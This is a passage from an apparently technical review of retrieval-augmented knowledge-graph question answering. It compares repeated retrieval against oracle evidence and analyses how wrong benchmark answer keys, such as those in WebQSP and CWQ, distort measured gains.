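| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning mode | 39.8 | 73.3 | 83.2 | 86.1 |

With GPT-4o, repeated retrieval beat the oracle by 26 points. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the oracle cut that lead to 4 points and lowered the share of the gap closed from 207% to 108%. The other two models show the same pattern.

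Repeated retrieval still leads by 3 to 4 points. Astaraki and colleagues attribute this to the model receiving each piece of evidence when its reasoning needs it. Longer replies can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its standard mode wrote more with the ideal paragraphs (910 tokens) than with repeated retrieval (715). But the retriever also supplied passages that the oracle did not contain, which might help by giving a second name for a chemical or stating a fact more clearly. Giving the models only the ideal paragraphs, one at a time, would separate the effect of timing from that of the extra passages.

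In Canedo's test with triples, models did worse when they received the correct triples one hop at a time than when they received the whole subgraph at once. The question's formal query fixed the steps in that test, whereas the chemistry models chose their own searches, so working in stages may help only when the model controls the steps.

With repeated retrieval, a model also misses some questions that it answers correctly from the ideal paragraphs. Mistral Large answered 13.8% of the questions correctly only with repeated retrieval, but its overall score was just 2.7 points higher than with the ideal paragraphs. It must therefore have answered about 11% of the questions correctly only with the ideal paragraphs.

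An oracle graph gives the highest possible score only if it contains everything useful and the model makes the best possible use of it. Some of Canedo's oracle graphs lacked useful information, and the model couldn't make the best use of the chemistry oracle when it left no room for reasoning. On GTSQA no retriever can beat the oracle, but only because a score can't exceed 100%.

### Wrong answer keys

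All of these calculations assume that the answer key is right. Zhang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) checked more than 1,000 question-answer pairs from 16 datasets by hand and judged only 57% factually correct on average. The rate was 52% for WebQSP and 49% for CWQ, the two most used datasets, and ranged from 20% for MetaQA, which covers films, to 99% for FreebaseQA. Most of the samples had only 60 questions, so the figure for any one dataset could easily be off by 10 points. Cattaneo and colleagues cite this audit as a reason for building GTSQA.

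Some keys are wrong. One gives 1984 as the year Michael Jordan returned to the NBA, but he debuted that year and returned in 1995. Other keys are for questions with no single answer. The key for "What does George Wilson do for a living?" is "American football player", but several well-known people and fictional characters have that name.

How errors in the answer key affect an experiment depends on whether the graph contains the same errors. Suppose a model truly gets 60 of 100 questions right on its own, 80 with a retriever and 95 with an oracle graph. Suppose also that the answer key is wrong on 40 of the questions, spread evenly over easy and hard ones.

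| Answer keys | Alone | Retriever | Oracle | Measured gain | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 60 | 80 | 95 | +20 | 57% |
| 40 wrong, graph correct | 36 | 48 | 57 | +12 | 57% |
| 40 wrong, graph has the same errors | 36 | 80 | 95 | +44 | 75% |

In the second row, true answers to those 40 questions never match the key. Every score and the gain shrink by 40%, but the share of the gap stays the same as long as the researchers measure the oracle's score. If they assume that the oracle scores 100%, the share falls from 50% with correct keys to 12 / 64, or 19%, with the faulty ones.

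The third row is more worrying because the graph contains the same false answer as the key, as when Freebase lists François Hollande as the president of France. The model alone gets no credit for giving the true answer, but it scores a point when it repeats the false answer from the graph. The measured gain more than doubles to 44 points, even though the graph reduces the number of questions the model answers truthfully from 60 to 48.

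Published scores suggest that something like this does happen, though not how often. Graph-Constrained Reasoning scored 92.2% on WebQSP. If only 52% of the keys are correct, about 40% of the questions were scored as hits against a faulty key. Some of those faults are harmless, because a model can match one correct answer in an incomplete list. A system that reads Freebase can also match a false key by finding the same false triple. But in El Khatib and Difallah's test, GPT-5.5 scored 79.1% on WebQSP without a graph. It must have matched many faulty keys too, either because the faults were mild or because it had seen the test answers in training. Cattaneo and colleagues consider the second explanation likely for models in general.

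Newer test sets have far better answer keys. Zhang and colleagues checked 300 items from KGQAGen-10k by hand and found 289 correct. At that rate, wrong keys could explain about 4 of the 15 points that GPT-4o lost even with the supporting triples. But KGQAGen-10k and GTSQA both take their keys from Wikidata, so a false triple in Wikidata produces a false key, and a model that repeats it is still marked correct.
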